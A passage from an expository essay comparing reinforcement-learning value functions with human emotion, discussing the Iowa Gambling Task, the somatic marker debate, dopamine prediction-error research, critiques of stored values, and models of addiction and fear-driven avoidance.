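This is the temporal-difference rule without the term for the next state. The learner doesn't need that term because each card's gain and any loss come at once, and drawing a card doesn't change what the other decks contain. Here r is the card's payout minus any penalty.

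*Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* (Chiu and Lin, 2007) lists the order of the cards. The first eight cards in deck B each pay $100 with no penalty. The estimate moves by a tenth of the error after each card, so it rises from 0 to 10, then to 19, and reaches about 57 after the eighth. The ninth card pays $100 but carries a $1,250 penalty, for a net loss of $1,150. The error is about −1,207, which lowers the estimate to about −64.

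After eight cards from deck D, the estimate would be only about 28, so until the big loss this learner's estimate for B is twice its estimate for D. After ten cards from each deck, its estimates are about −47 for B and 8 for D, so it prefers D, the better deck. It can learn this without a body or any understanding of the game, but it has to draw enough cards from B to get the big loss, and then give up a preference that all its earlier experience supported.

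### What the patients did

In the 1994 study, Bechara and his colleagues compared EVR and six other patients with ventromedial damage to 44 healthy people and nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, several of whom had poor memories. The healthy people tried all the decks and at first drew repeatedly from A and B, then gradually moved to C and D. The nine patients with other damage did just as well. EVR and the other ventromedial patients also tried all the decks at first, but they kept going back to A and B. According to Damasio, they lost the whole loan and had to borrow more.

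EVR played the game three more times (a month later, the day after that, and after six months) and never got better. Five healthy people who repeated the game improved. The researchers had chosen patients known to make bad decisions in daily life, so the study cannot show how common the failure is among people with such damage.

Like healthy people, the patients avoided a deck for a while after a large loss, but they returned to it after a few more cards. The simple learner would not do this, because its estimate for a deck stays the same until it draws from that deck again. A patient might return because the memory of the loss fades and the estimate drifts back toward zero. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) cites another explanation, from a mathematical model of the patients' choices in which the latest outcome mattered more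 than the whole history. With a step size of 0.5 instead of 0.1, three ordinary wins would bring the estimate for deck B back above zero after the $1,250 loss. But the player would have to return to B to draw those three cards, so learning too fast cannot by itself explain why a patient goes back.

Bechara and colleagues concluded in 1994 that the patients were insensitive to the future. To rule out simpler explanations, they made a version of the task in which the penalty came immediately and the reward came later. Patients who were just drawn to rewards or indifferent to penalties should have played this version differently, but the patients again seemed to be guided by the immediate result.

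Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, found a flaw in this conclusion. In the original game, what happens on one card has no consequences later. Choosing from deck B makes a large loss more likely on that card, so a player who cared only about the next card should still learn to avoid it. A learner with a discount factor of γ = 0 therefore plays as well as any other. Players need many cards only to learn each deck's average payoff. The game tests whether people can learn the values of four uncertain options. It doesn't require them to assign credit over a long horizon, so even a perfect result could not show that emotions help people pursue distant goals.

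### Responses before the card

Skin-conductance recordings provide the evidence that most resembles a missing value function. In *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996), the Iowa group took these recordings from seven patients and 12 healthy people during the game. In Damasio's summary, the healthy players began to respond in the few seconds before they drew from a bad deck, and these responses grew as the game went on. They showed nothing comparable before drawing from a good deck. The patients had no such anticipatory responses, but they responded normally when they lost money.

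We would expect this dissociation if the reward signal still worked but the prediction of reward did not. People with damage to the amygdala make this interpretation more attractive. They also play badly, but *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens, 2025) reports that they have no skin responses to wins or losses either. A learner that never registers a reward cannot learn a value from it, so the amygdala patients could lack the reward signal and the ventromedial patients the prediction. However, the groups are very small, and a skin response is only an indirect sign of either.

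If players sweat only because they already know which decks are bad, the sweating may have no effect on their choices. Damasio thought this less plausible. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues addressed the possibility in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (*Science*, 1997), which reported an experiment that became much better known than the others. They stopped the game after 20 cards and then after every ten, and asked the players for everything they knew about what was going on and how they felt about it.

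At about card 50, the healthy players began to express a hunch that decks A and B were riskier, and some could explain the game by about card 80. The researchers reported that the players' anticipatory responses and preference for the good decks had begun before the hunch. The study had only ten healthy players. According to a Seattle Times news report, *Study* (1997), seven of them could explain how to win by card 80, and the other three still made good choices. Several patients also worked out which decks were bad, but they kept drawing from them and showed no anticipatory responses. Bechara and his colleagues concluded that people may need unconscious biases to choose well, even when they know the facts.

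### How much the players knew

Open questions are a poor way to find out what people know, since players may leave out guesses they aren't sure of. Maia and McClelland therefore repeated the experiment with two groups of 20 students. One group answered the original questions, and the other answered a detailed questionnaire at the same points in the game. Players in the second group had to rate each deck, estimate its average result, its penalties and how often they occurred, and name the deck they would choose if they could draw from only one for the rest of the game.

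Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice. The Iowa group had counted every card from A or B as a mistake, although these decks look best at the start. The simple learner above, which is right to prefer deck B after eight wins, would have scored badly. Maia and McClelland instead counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had paid that player best so far.

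When asked the detailed questions, most students knew of a good deck at every point, including the first. They reported this knowledge more reliably than they acted on it. Nearly every student who chose well could name a good deck, and most could give figures that justified the choice. The researchers replicated the Iowa group's significant results with the students who were asked the original questions. They also noted that in the 1997 study, players' preference for the good decks before they had any hunch was not statistically significant.

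In their 2005 reply, Bechara and colleagues accepted the finding but denied that it damaged the theory. They wrote that their central claim was that emotional signals assist decisions, whether or not the person is conscious of the signals or of the facts. They pointed to the patients who understood the game and still lost. They also asked why patients who know which decks are bad don't have the skin responses, if knowledge produces those responses.

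Maia and McClelland had already answered that if conscious knowledge normally drives both the choice and the sweating, damage that cuts its connection to both would produce such patients. In a further response, Maia and McClelland (2005) reported that by card 50 at least 80 percent of their students knew that the $50 decks were better, and that the Iowa data contained no significant difference in skin responses before that point. They attributed the gap between what students knew and what they chose to exploration, since a player who is unsure of the averages should sometimes try a deck that looks worse to learn more about it.

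Both sides thus agree that these patients have trouble acting on what they know. They disagree about whether the bodily signal helps turn knowledge into choice or is only a side effect. The 1997 experiment cannot settle this, because the researchers recorded the signals without changing them. The dispute over consciousness matters less for the comparison with value functions. A student who says that deck B loses about $25 a card is reporting a value estimate, and being aware of the estimate does not stop it from guiding a choice.

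### What a skin response measures

The bad decks have more variable results than the good ones, as well as lower averages. Over the first ten cards, the net results of the bad decks, A and B, have standard deviations of about 135 and 375 dollars, compared with 25 and 75 for the good decks, C and D. The players might therefore be sweating because the next card is uncertain, rather than because they expect it to be bad.

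Tomb and colleagues separated the two explanations in 2002. According to Maia and McClelland, they changed the game so that the good decks had the more variable results. Players now had larger responses before drawing from the good decks, and still chose them more often. Damasio's group replied that these responses might reflect a positive bodily state that attracted players to the good decks. That is possible, but the same rise in sweating would then mean "avoid" in one game and "choose" in the other. Maia and McClelland pointed out that the brain would need some other bodily information to tell these apart, and the Iowa group had not identified any.

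People whose bodies respond very little to events provide another test of the theory. When Damasio presented it at a meeting, the neuroscientist Barry Everitt asked whether changing people's bodily responses would change how they gamble. Damasio answered that it should usually make little difference, because adults mostly use the as-if loop. He thought, though, that evidence from people with damaged spinal cords or nerves suggested some effect. In 2004, Heims and colleagues tested patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that control the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands. These patients could still do well at the gambling game.

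This is strong evidence against any version of the theory in which each good decision needs a new response from the body. Damasio had proposed the as-if loop eight years earlier, so he didn't invent it to explain away this result. But the loop weakens his other evidence. If the brain usually bypasses the body, the sweating of healthy players before a bad card is probably a by-product of the marker and not part of how it works. The as-if loop also becomes hard to distinguish from an ordinary value signal that has nothing to do with the body. One remaining difference is that the theory requires the signal to pass through brain regions that represent the body.

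A 2019 meta-analysis by Simonovic and colleagues found a modest relation between anticipatory skin responses and good play across studies, so the pattern the Iowa group reported was not just an accident of one small sample. But learning the decks well might make a player both choose better and sweat more, even if the sweating had no influence on the choice.

### Reversing a first impression

When Damasio presented the theory, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop suggested a simpler explanation for the patients' losses. All players start by favoring decks A and B, so perhaps the patients form that preference normally and then cannot suppress it. Damasio conceded that this was possible, but found it more interesting that the patients did not correct the failure even after realizing that their strategy was losing money.

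Later experiments gave Bishop's suggestion much more support. In a study by Rolls and colleagues, which Maia and McClelland describe, patients with damage to the lower frontal lobes saw one of two patterns at a time on a touch screen. Touching one pattern earned a point, and touching the other lost one. Once the patients had learned this, the experimenters reversed the rule. The patients could say that it had changed but went on responding as before. Fellows and Farah found the same difficulty in patients whose damage was confined to the ventromedial region, and the patients who had more difficulty with the task also had more trouble in daily life.

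In a version of the gambling game published in 2005, Fellows and Farah then changed the order of the cards so that decks A and B no longer looked so attractive at first. The ventromedial patients did about as well as healthy people. The simple learner shows why the order could matter. If the $1,250 loss had been the first card of deck B, the estimate would have gone from 0 to −115, and the learner would never have had a preference to overcome.

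The result is hard to reconcile with a general loss of markers. The shuffled decks were just as uncertain and had the same averages, so a patient without markers should have played them badly too. It is also hard to reconcile with a general loss of values, because choosing well among the shuffled decks requires some estimate of what they pay. The patients may have trouble only with changing an estimate, or with acting on a changed estimate. The second possibility fits the patients on the touch-screen task better, since they noticed that the rule had changed.

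Bechara and colleagues replied in 2005 that reversing a preference requires a stop signal, which is itself a somatic marker. They added that many ventromedial patients excel at the card-sorting test, which also involves rule changes, and that the patients do leave a bad deck after a loss. Maia and McClelland objected that switching from sorting by color to sorting by shape depends on a different part of the frontal lobes than learning that the reward has moved from one object to another. This makes the card-sorting test less relevant, but the point about leaving a deck is harder to dismiss, because a patient who drops deck B after a loss and soon comes back does not seem stuck on a first impression.

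Calling the stop signal a marker also raises a problem, because the signal may not pass through the body. The ventromedial cortex connects directly to the striatum, a deep brain region involved in selecting actions, and damage to the relevant part of the striatum also impairs reversal. Maia and McClelland argued that reversal probably uses this direct route. They cited Rolls, who thought it would be noisy and inefficient for the brain to send a signal out through the body and read it back before acting. They also mentioned experiments on the amygdala, in which one part was needed for bodily reactions to a threat and another for learned actions. If the ventromedial cortex is divided similarly, flat skin responses could accompany bad choices without causing them. Nobody had looked for this division in the ventromedial cortex when they wrote.

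### Healthy players and deck B

The argument from the patients depends on healthy people learning to avoid both bad decks, but in many studies they do not. Steingroever and colleagues reviewed such results in 2013, and Latibeaudiere and colleagues report that in 13 of 17 studies participants chose the losing deck B as often as the winning deck D. Both decks give a loss on one card in ten.

Chiu and Lin argue that players mainly follow how often they win or lose. Players prefer deck C to deck A even though both have the same number of penalties. Chiu and Lin attribute this to the size of deck C's penalties, many of which are exactly $50 and so just cancel the pay. Over the 40 cards of the schedule, deck C averages 6.25 gains, 2.5 draws and 1.25 losses per ten cards. To test their explanation, Chiu and Lin changed the amounts so that deck C produced five visible losses in ten cards, like deck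 A, while each deck's final result stayed the same. The 48 students who played this version twice chose A and C about equally often and preferred B and D to both, even in the second game.

A learner can reproduce this preference if its reward differs from money. Suppose it records every gain as 1, every draw as 0 and every loss as −1, regardless of size. On the original decks, its average reward is 0.8 for B and D, 0.5 for C and 0 for A. It would lose money on deck B even though its values are accurate for its own reward. Healthy players presumably care more about amounts than this learner does, but the example shows that poor results don't have to come from an inaccurate value function.

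The finding is a problem for the somatic-marker theory, which holds that intact markers lead people to the better decks. Damasio's wording even suggests that the marker for deck B would attract people to it, because the feeling usually associated with that deck is the pleasure of winning $100. The theory lacks a learning rule that specifies how much one terrible card counts against nine pleasant ones, so it doesn't determine whether the marker for deck B should be good or bad.

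Supporters of the theory can answer that it was never based on the game. Bechara and colleagues wrote in 2005 that the main evidence came from patients with intact intellects and impaired emotions, and from their flat responses to disturbing pictures. But Dunn and Lawrence, in a critical review, described the evidence as based largely on the gambling game. If Bechara and colleagues are right, the problems with the game don't undermine the theory, but it then depends only on the fact that flat emotion and bad decisions occur together in the same patients.

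### Recent experiments

Later researchers have tried to change players' emotions instead of only recording them. Singh (2024), in *Bittersweet memories and somatic marker hypothesis*, asked students to write about emotional events from their lives, such as passing a difficult entrance exam or going through a breakup, before playing the game. In an experiment with 137 students, those who recalled a negative event and then a positive one chose the decks with better long-term results more often than those who recalled the positive event first. The order did not affect how much they favored decks with rare losses. In a second experiment, with 71 men, those whose mood changed after the memory, from negative to positive or the reverse, also tended to make better long-term choices.

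Singh proposes that switching between emotions exercises the control players need to give up a tempting deck. The recalled events had nothing to do with the cards, so the emotions could not have been learned predictions about particular decks. If the effect holds up, it supports the weaker claim that emotions modulate how people learn or use values. It also suggests that controlling an emotion can help more than having one.

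Other researchers question whether players learn long-run values at all. Latibeaudiere and colleagues describe a model in which players simply stay with a deck after a win and leave it after a loss. In a direct comparison, it fitted people's choices better than a well-known model in which players learn an expected value for each deck, and about as well as a model in which those expectations gradually fade. People may combine both strategies. Adults, unlike children and adolescents, moved toward the good decks over the game, which is hard to explain with the simple rule alone.

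Researchers have also begun to record brain waves, which change within fractions of a second, much faster than skin responses. In one version of the game, the computer selects a deck and the player decides whether to play or pass, so the experimenter can measure the response to each deck before the decision. Latibeaudiere and colleagues list a study of 57 people in which a wave called the P300 was larger for the bad decks than for the good ones before the decision. Results are less consistent for the response after the card is revealed. In healthy people, some studies found a larger P300 after wins and others after losses.

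## Value signals in the brain: dopamine, self-correction and addiction

The gambling task showed that people can learn which decks pay, but measuring their sweat cannot reveal what their brains compute as they learn. Better evidence comes from midbrain cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine into the striatum and the frontal cortex. The firing of these cells resembles the prediction error in reinforcement learning so closely that many neuroscientists concluded that the brain learns values in much the same way as the algorithm. Others think dopamine has a different function, and some doubt that the brain stores values at all.

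### The dopamine recordings

Wolfram Schultz spent more than a decade recording from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared the results with temporal-difference learning. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on to get a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons now fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell well below its resting rate when the juice should have come.

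The prediction error is the reward plus the new estimate minus the old one. Suppose the juice is worth 1, there is no discounting, and the trained monkey's estimate is 0 before the light and 1 after it. The errors then match the firing:

| Event | Reward | New estimate | Old estimate | Error | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | burst |
| Light, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | burst |
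| Juice, after training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no change |
| No juice, after training | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | dip |

In the four-state chain described earlier, all the errors eventually vanished, but here the error at the light remains because the monkey cannot predict when the light will come on.

The dip in firing came more than a second after the light, with no new sight or sound to trigger it, so the monkey's brain must have stored when the juice was due. In a later experiment, the juice came half a second early or late. The neurons fired at the juice in both cases, but their firing dipped at the usual time only when the juice was late. A signal that only registered pleasant events would not dip when the juice failed to arrive on time.

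The theory also made a prediction that depends on bootstrapping. Once a monkey has learned that one light is followed by a second light and then by juice, the neurons should fire only at the first light. If the second light then fails to appear, their firing should dip when that light was due, even though the juice is not due yet.

These neurons signal the error in the brain's expectation, not the expected value. The brain needs an expectation to compute that error, so we can infer that it has a value function, but the recordings do not show where the brain keeps it. The signal also contains very little detail. The neurons responded the same way to a morsel of apple and to juice, and they did not fire in response to unpleasant events such as a puff of air on the hand. Schultz and colleagues pointed out that an animal with only this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

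In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) call the similarity between dopamine signals and prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues* (2026) describes a similar brain signal in people, which shifts from the feedback to the cue that predicts it. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) argues that fixed wiring in the brain compares successive value estimates.

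Researchers have also tested whether the signal causes learning. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it learns almost nothing about a sound that is later played with the light before the same food. The theory explains this effect, called blocking, by noting that the rat already expects the food, so the error is zero. Dudhabhate and Costa describe an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues activated rats' dopamine neurons with optogenetics, a technique that makes selected cells respond to light. This artificial error was enough to make the rats learn about a cue they would otherwise have ignored.

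Dopamine activity only partly matches a prediction error. Only 55 to 80 percent of the neurons in the original recordings responded as described, and researchers have since found many dopamine neurons whose firing looks nothing like a prediction error. The resemblance is clearest in cells that project to the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. Even there, dopamine climbed steadily in a 2013 experiment as animals approached a reward they fully expected, when the error should have been zero. That looks more like a value than an error. The theory can explain the climb by assuming that the animal's estimate of value rises more and more steeply near the goal, but this assumption was added after the fact. Dudhabhate and Costa note that the simple prediction-error model mostly holds in tasks that a simple model can solve.

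### Dopamine as a learning rate

In the update rule, the size of each change is the step size times the error. The standard theory identifies dopamine with the error. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) argues that dopamine acts more like the step size, and that it changes the animal's policy directly instead of teaching it values.

Researchers trained thirsty mice with a half-second tone, followed a second later by sweetened water. The mice got the water whatever they did, but they learned to collect it faster, partly by starting to lick before it came. In their model, the mouse compares how quickly it got the water with how quickly it expected to and adjusts its behavior accordingly, while dopamine determines only how large the adjustment is.

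To compare the theories, Coddington and colleagues roughly doubled the natural dopamine response to the water. One group of mice received the extra dopamine only on trials in which they had licked before the water arrived, and another only on trials in which they had not. If dopamine signals a positive error, or strengthens whatever the animal has just done, the first group should have learned to lick more. Instead, it licked less, and the second group licked more.

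The learning-rate model had predicted this odd result. A mouse that licks in advance is already doing nearly as well as it can, so chance variation mostly makes it slower than expected, and extra dopamine makes it learn too much from these bad trials. If a mouse doesn't lick in advance, chance variation mostly improves its performance, and extra dopamine makes it learn more from the better trials.

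When the researchers used much stronger stimulation on the trials with licking, the effect reversed and the mice licked more. Dopamine signals several times larger than natural ones therefore seem to act as error signals even where natural ones do not. Coddington and colleagues write that such strong stimulation is common in the field. Some experiments that seemed to show that dopamine is an error signal may have shown only the effects of unnaturally large amounts of it.

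The main comparison involved eleven mice and one simple task, so it doesn't overturn decades of recordings. The model is also compatible with something like a value function, because it still needs an expectation of how well the mouse will do to compare with its actual performance.

A newer challenge concerns the timing of learning. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught mice that a tone precedes sugar water. One group waited 60 seconds between trials and the other 600 seconds. The first group learned after about 94 trials and the second after about nine, so both took roughly an hour and a half despite the tenfold difference in trials. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after about a tenth as many trials in the second group. Learning per trial was also proportional to the time between trials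 when mice learned to fear a tone that preceded a shock.

If a temporal-difference learner with a fixed step size had ten times as many trials in the same time, it would learn about ten times as much. One could make the step size proportional to the time since the last reward, but the standard theory doesn't explain why it should be. Burke and colleagues prefer a model in which a reward triggers a backward search for whatever preceded it. In this model, the brain still learns to predict rewards, but not by correcting a forecast at each step.

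### Neurons that follow value

Researchers looking for value estimates in the brain have most often studied the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eye sockets and borders the ventromedial region that was damaged in Elliot. Some of its neurons respond to an odor that predicts a certain juice. According to *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025), this response weakens once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. The odor hasn't changed, so the neurons must be sensitive to how much the animal currently wants the juice.

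*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) describes three groups of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between goods. The first group tracks the value of one particular offer, the second tracks the value of whichever offer the monkey chooses, and the third indicates which good it chose. These neurons respond consistently whatever the alternatives are, which would help to explain why choices are usually transitive. Electrical stimulation of the region changes what monkeys choose, so the activity probably contributes to the choice.

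Brain scans in people also show value-related activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which fits the finding that patients with damage there choose inconsistently even between colors. But most of these experiments measure how much someone wants a particular item, such as a drop of juice. That is closer to the reward r than to the expected return V, and a brain could represent one without the other.

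### The case against stored values

Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), argue that the brain doesn't usually assign each option a number on a common scale and then compare the numbers. They accept that it can do this when necessary.

Part of their argument against a single internal scale of value comes from behavior. A thirsty person can choose between an orange and a car without working out what either is worth. Someone looking for an apartment could compare rents first and consider the neighborhood only if the rents are similar, and experiments suggest people tend to look at options attribute by attribute. Different ways of measuring people's preferences also give conflicting results, when they should agree if people consulted a single scale. Rules of thumb can also produce consistently circular preferences, which noise in a single scale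 would not explain.

They are equally skeptical of the recordings. In the study that first reported value neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a cell responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. This response looks like the result of a comparison rather than an input to one. Other neurons fire less as value rises, and most show no relation to it. Since most experiments use only a few options, neurons that identify the options could seem to track value by chance. Value is also hard to separate from attention, arousal and vigor, which all increase when something good is on offer.

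Hayden and Niv propose a test that nobody had carried out when they wrote. If neurons represent amounts on a common scale, an unfamiliar combination of two 0.05-milliliter juice offers should produce about the same activity as a single 0.10-milliliter offer.

They suggest instead that the brain learns policies directly. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that stores only a policy may end up always choosing the third, with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0 for the four actions. Its choices are optimal, but nobody could work out the amounts of juice from those strengths.

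An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues fits this suggestion. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. Later they chose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. They tended to choose the punishing one, apparently because it had been the right choice in its original pair. A learner would make this mistake if it stored advantages rather than expected rewards. The result is therefore stronger evidence against absolute values than against value-like quantities in general.

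Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that learning a policy directly does not get rid of value. The methods in question, called policy-gradient methods, change the policy in proportion to

Q(s,a) ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and the gradient ∇ is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. The learner multiplies that direction by the action's value, so it has to estimate the value. The simplest of these methods, REINFORCE, uses the return received after the action. The immediate reward would be enough only if actions had no later consequences. That is true in the Iowa gambling task and many other laboratory experiments, which may be why learning without values looks easier than it is.

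This is correct, but REINFORCE calculates a value only after the result is known, uses it once and keeps no record of it. Halfway through a task, it has no estimate of how well the task is going. If emotions are forecasts, people need a lasting estimate that they can consult before the end, and Fox and Loewenstein's argument does not show that people have one.

Hayden and Niv's argument doesn't show that the brain lacks a value function. One of the systems they recommend has a separate critic that learns the values of states. They reject the idea that the brain assigns values to individual goods or stores values for individual actions, but a brain that did neither could still have a general sense of how well things are going. The burst of dopamine at the light that predicts juice, well before the juice arrives, is evidence for some such expectation, whatever one concludes about the orbitofrontal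 cortex.

The brain may also use several learning methods at once. In *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), Adam Marblestone, who formerly worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, told Patel that parts of the striatum and connected regions probably run a very simple form of reinforcement learning over a limited set of actions. He suggested that the cortex may separately learn a model of the world that includes when rewards occur.

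More recent recordings partly support both sides. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, offered monkeys options whose attributes appeared as separate cues, and tracked where the monkeys looked. Neurons represented the value of the attribute the monkey was looking at, independently of the option's other attributes. This is consistent with comparing options one attribute at a time, as the apartment hunter does when comparing rents first. But the neurons still represented value, though for single attributes rather than for whole options, as the standard theory assumed. *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a 2026 review, still lists whether choices always require a single combined value as an unresolved question.

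### The teenage driver

Sutskever's argument depends more on what values allow people to do than on where they are stored. In the November 2025 interview, Patel remarked that a teenager learns to drive without any prebuilt, verifiable reward. Sutskever answered that teenagers have their value function, a general sense through which they immediately notice how badly they are driving and how unconfident they are, and that they are ready to drive after ten hours.

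Ten hours is an optimistic figure for learning to drive. Britain's driving agency has put the average for people who pass its test at about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice. For much of that time, an instructor sits beside the learner and provides external feedback. Sutskever acknowledged that evolution may have supplied much of the necessary vision, and that at five he could probably recognize cars well enough to drive. But an instructor comments on only a small fraction of a learner's movements, and the learner has to notice and correct most of the rest.

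Songbirds provide the best evidence of how an animal can evaluate its own performance. A young male zebra finch memorizes an adult's song and practices until his own resembles it, without food or any other external reward. In 2016, Gadagkar and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in singing finches while playing sounds that made one syllable seem to go wrong on some renditions. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and more when a distortion was likely but did not occur. The size of the response depended on how often the distortion occurred, as it should if the neurons compare each attempt with what the bird expects.

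This looks like the monkeys' response to juice, but the bird's own brain produces the reward, based on how well the sound matches the song it remembers. The dopamine neurons then signal whether the match was better or worse than expected. Sutskever credited the teenager's self-correction to a value function, but a value function only predicts reward. A learner without a teacher also needs an internal standard that generates the reward. The finch gets this standard from an adult, and a teenager probably gets much of it in a similar way, from years as a passenger. Driving also provides some ordinary punishments, such as the fright of drifting toward a parked truck.

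Confidence can serve as a standard too. In 2016, Guggenmos and colleagues had people make difficult judgments about the orientation of visual patterns without telling them whether they were right. The participants rated their confidence, and many got better with practice. The researchers modeled confidence as the reward and calculated the error on each trial as the difference between the person's confidence and the confidence they had expected. Activity in brain regions that dopamine neurons supply followed both the expected confidence and the error, and people with a stronger error signal learned more.

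The brain scans measure blood flow rather than dopamine, so they are weaker evidence than the recordings from finches. The mechanism is also flawed because it strengthens mistakes when someone is confident but wrong. For example, a teenager who feels comfortable driving too close to the car in front gets no negative prediction error from confidence, and may get none from driving itself until that car brakes.

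### Addiction, overeating and avoidance

Sutskever called the human value function "very, very robust", with a few exceptions around addiction. The best-known explanation of addiction in these terms is a model that the neuroscientist David Redish published in 2004. An ordinary reward stops producing errors once the person expects it. Redish proposed that some drugs add a surge of dopamine, D, that expectation cannot cancel:

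error = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

The error never falls below D, however high the estimate rises. Suppose a drug brings an ordinary reward of 1 and a surge (D) of 0.5, nothing else follows, and the step size is 0.1. The estimate starts at 0 and passes 1 after eleven uses. From then on the error stays at 0.5, so each use adds 0.05 to the estimate. After 100 uses the estimate is about 5.5, and it keeps rising for as long as the person takes the drug. If the drug instead brought an ordinary reward of 1.5 and no surge, the estimate would level off at 1.5.

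The model explains why someone might give up more and more for a drug that is no more enjoyable than before. It also has a biological basis. Schultz and colleagues note that amphetamine and cocaine are addictive partly because they prolong dopamine's effect on other cells. Experiments by Coddington and colleagues add some support, because very large dopamine signals did act as positive errors in their mice.

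But one of the model's predictions has not held up well. If a drug always produces a positive prediction error, an animal should learn about a second cue even when the first already predicts the drug, so blocking should not occur. In 2007, Panlilio and colleagues tested this in rats with cocaine and found that blocking did occur, which suggests that the rats had come to expect the drug in the usual way. Many people also give up drugs when their circumstances change, which is hard to explain if their estimates have risen without limit. Dudhabhate and Costa mention unbounded prediction errors as one proposal about addiction and say that it remains much debated.

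Human valuation also fails in more ordinary ways. Hunger can mislead people, as in Sutskever's example, even when they predict the reward accurately. A person who expects to enjoy a slice of cake after a large dinner is usually right, so there is no prediction error to correct the estimate. The problem is the reward itself, which evolved when food was harder to get.

Variety makes this worse. Eating a food reduces the reward value of that food in particular, which encourages animals to switch to another and so obtain a range of nutrients (*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, 2025). A modern kitchen usually has another food to switch to. Processing also affects how much people eat. In 2019, Kevin Hall and colleagues had 20 adults live in a clinic for four weeks and eat as much as they liked, spending two weeks on ultra-processed food and two on unprocessed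 food. Both diets offered the same amounts of calories, sugar and fat, but people ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet.

Fear can leave an estimate wrong for years even when the reward is sensible and the learning mechanism is intact. Suppose a dog bites a woman in a park. Her estimate for going into the park falls sharply, which is reasonable after one bad experience. While she still sometimes goes there, the park's low estimate also lowers her estimate for the street that leads to it. If she then avoids both, neither estimate can recover, because she never finds out what would have happened. The simple learner in the gambling task had the same problem with any deck it stopped choosing.

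Avoiding harm can also be rewarding in itself. *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain* (2022) reports that levodopa, a drug that raises dopamine levels, made people learn faster from pain they had avoided, but not from pain they received. The brain seems to treat escaping an expected harm as a better outcome than expected. The woman who takes a detour and meets no dog therefore learns that the detour works, though the dog may have moved away long ago. In the early 1950s, Richard Solomon and colleagues trained dogs to jump over a barrier when a signal warned of a shock. Many of the dogs were still jumping 200 trials after the researchers turned the shocks off. Exposure therapy has people approach what they fear, which gives them the experience they need to correct the estimate.

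## Whether an emotion is a reward, a value estimate or a prediction error

The woman who avoids the park after a dog bite is afraid of it, and the previous section treated her fear as a low value estimate. But in a reinforcement learner, her fear could instead correspond to a negative reward, which she tries to escape, or to a prediction error, which signals that her prospects have just worsened. Which of these it is affects what we can conclude from patients like Elliot. If emotions were only prediction errors, losing them would impair learning but not choice, just as removing a critic used only in training would.

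An example shows how far the quantities can differ. Suppose a man is one of ten people in a draw for a holiday worth 10 to him. The organizers announce a shortlist of two, and later the winner. He makes the shortlist and wins, then waits some months before he leaves. Without discounting, the quantities are:

| Moment | Reward | Value estimate | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortlist | 0 | 1 | 0 |
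| He makes the shortlist | 0 | 5 | +4 |
| He wins | 0 | 10 | +5 |
| A month later, still at home | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| The holiday, exactly as good as expected | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Each column resembles a familiar feeling. The reward is like enjoying the beach, the value estimate is like looking forward to it for months, and the prediction error is like the thrill of hearing the announcement. Theorists differ on which of these quantities they treat as emotion.

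### The rival theories

The idea that an emotion is a value estimate is decades older than Sutskever's interview. In 1982, Stevo Bozinovski described a learning system, the crossbar adaptive array, that receives no rewards from outside. It starts with inborn emotions toward a few situations and learns the rest from those. When action a in situation s leads to situation s′, it makes the update

w(a,s) ← w(a,s) + v(s′)

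Here w(a,s) is the system's preference for the action, and v(s′) is its emotion toward the place it has reached, computed from the preferences stored for that place. A child who loves her grandmother's kitchen might similarly come to feel glad at the garden gate, and later at the last bend in the road. This is a form of bootstrapping, and it lets the system learn to reach good places. But the rule never subtracts the old estimate, so it has no term for disappointment, and w is a running total that grows with repetition rather than a calibrated forecast of the return.

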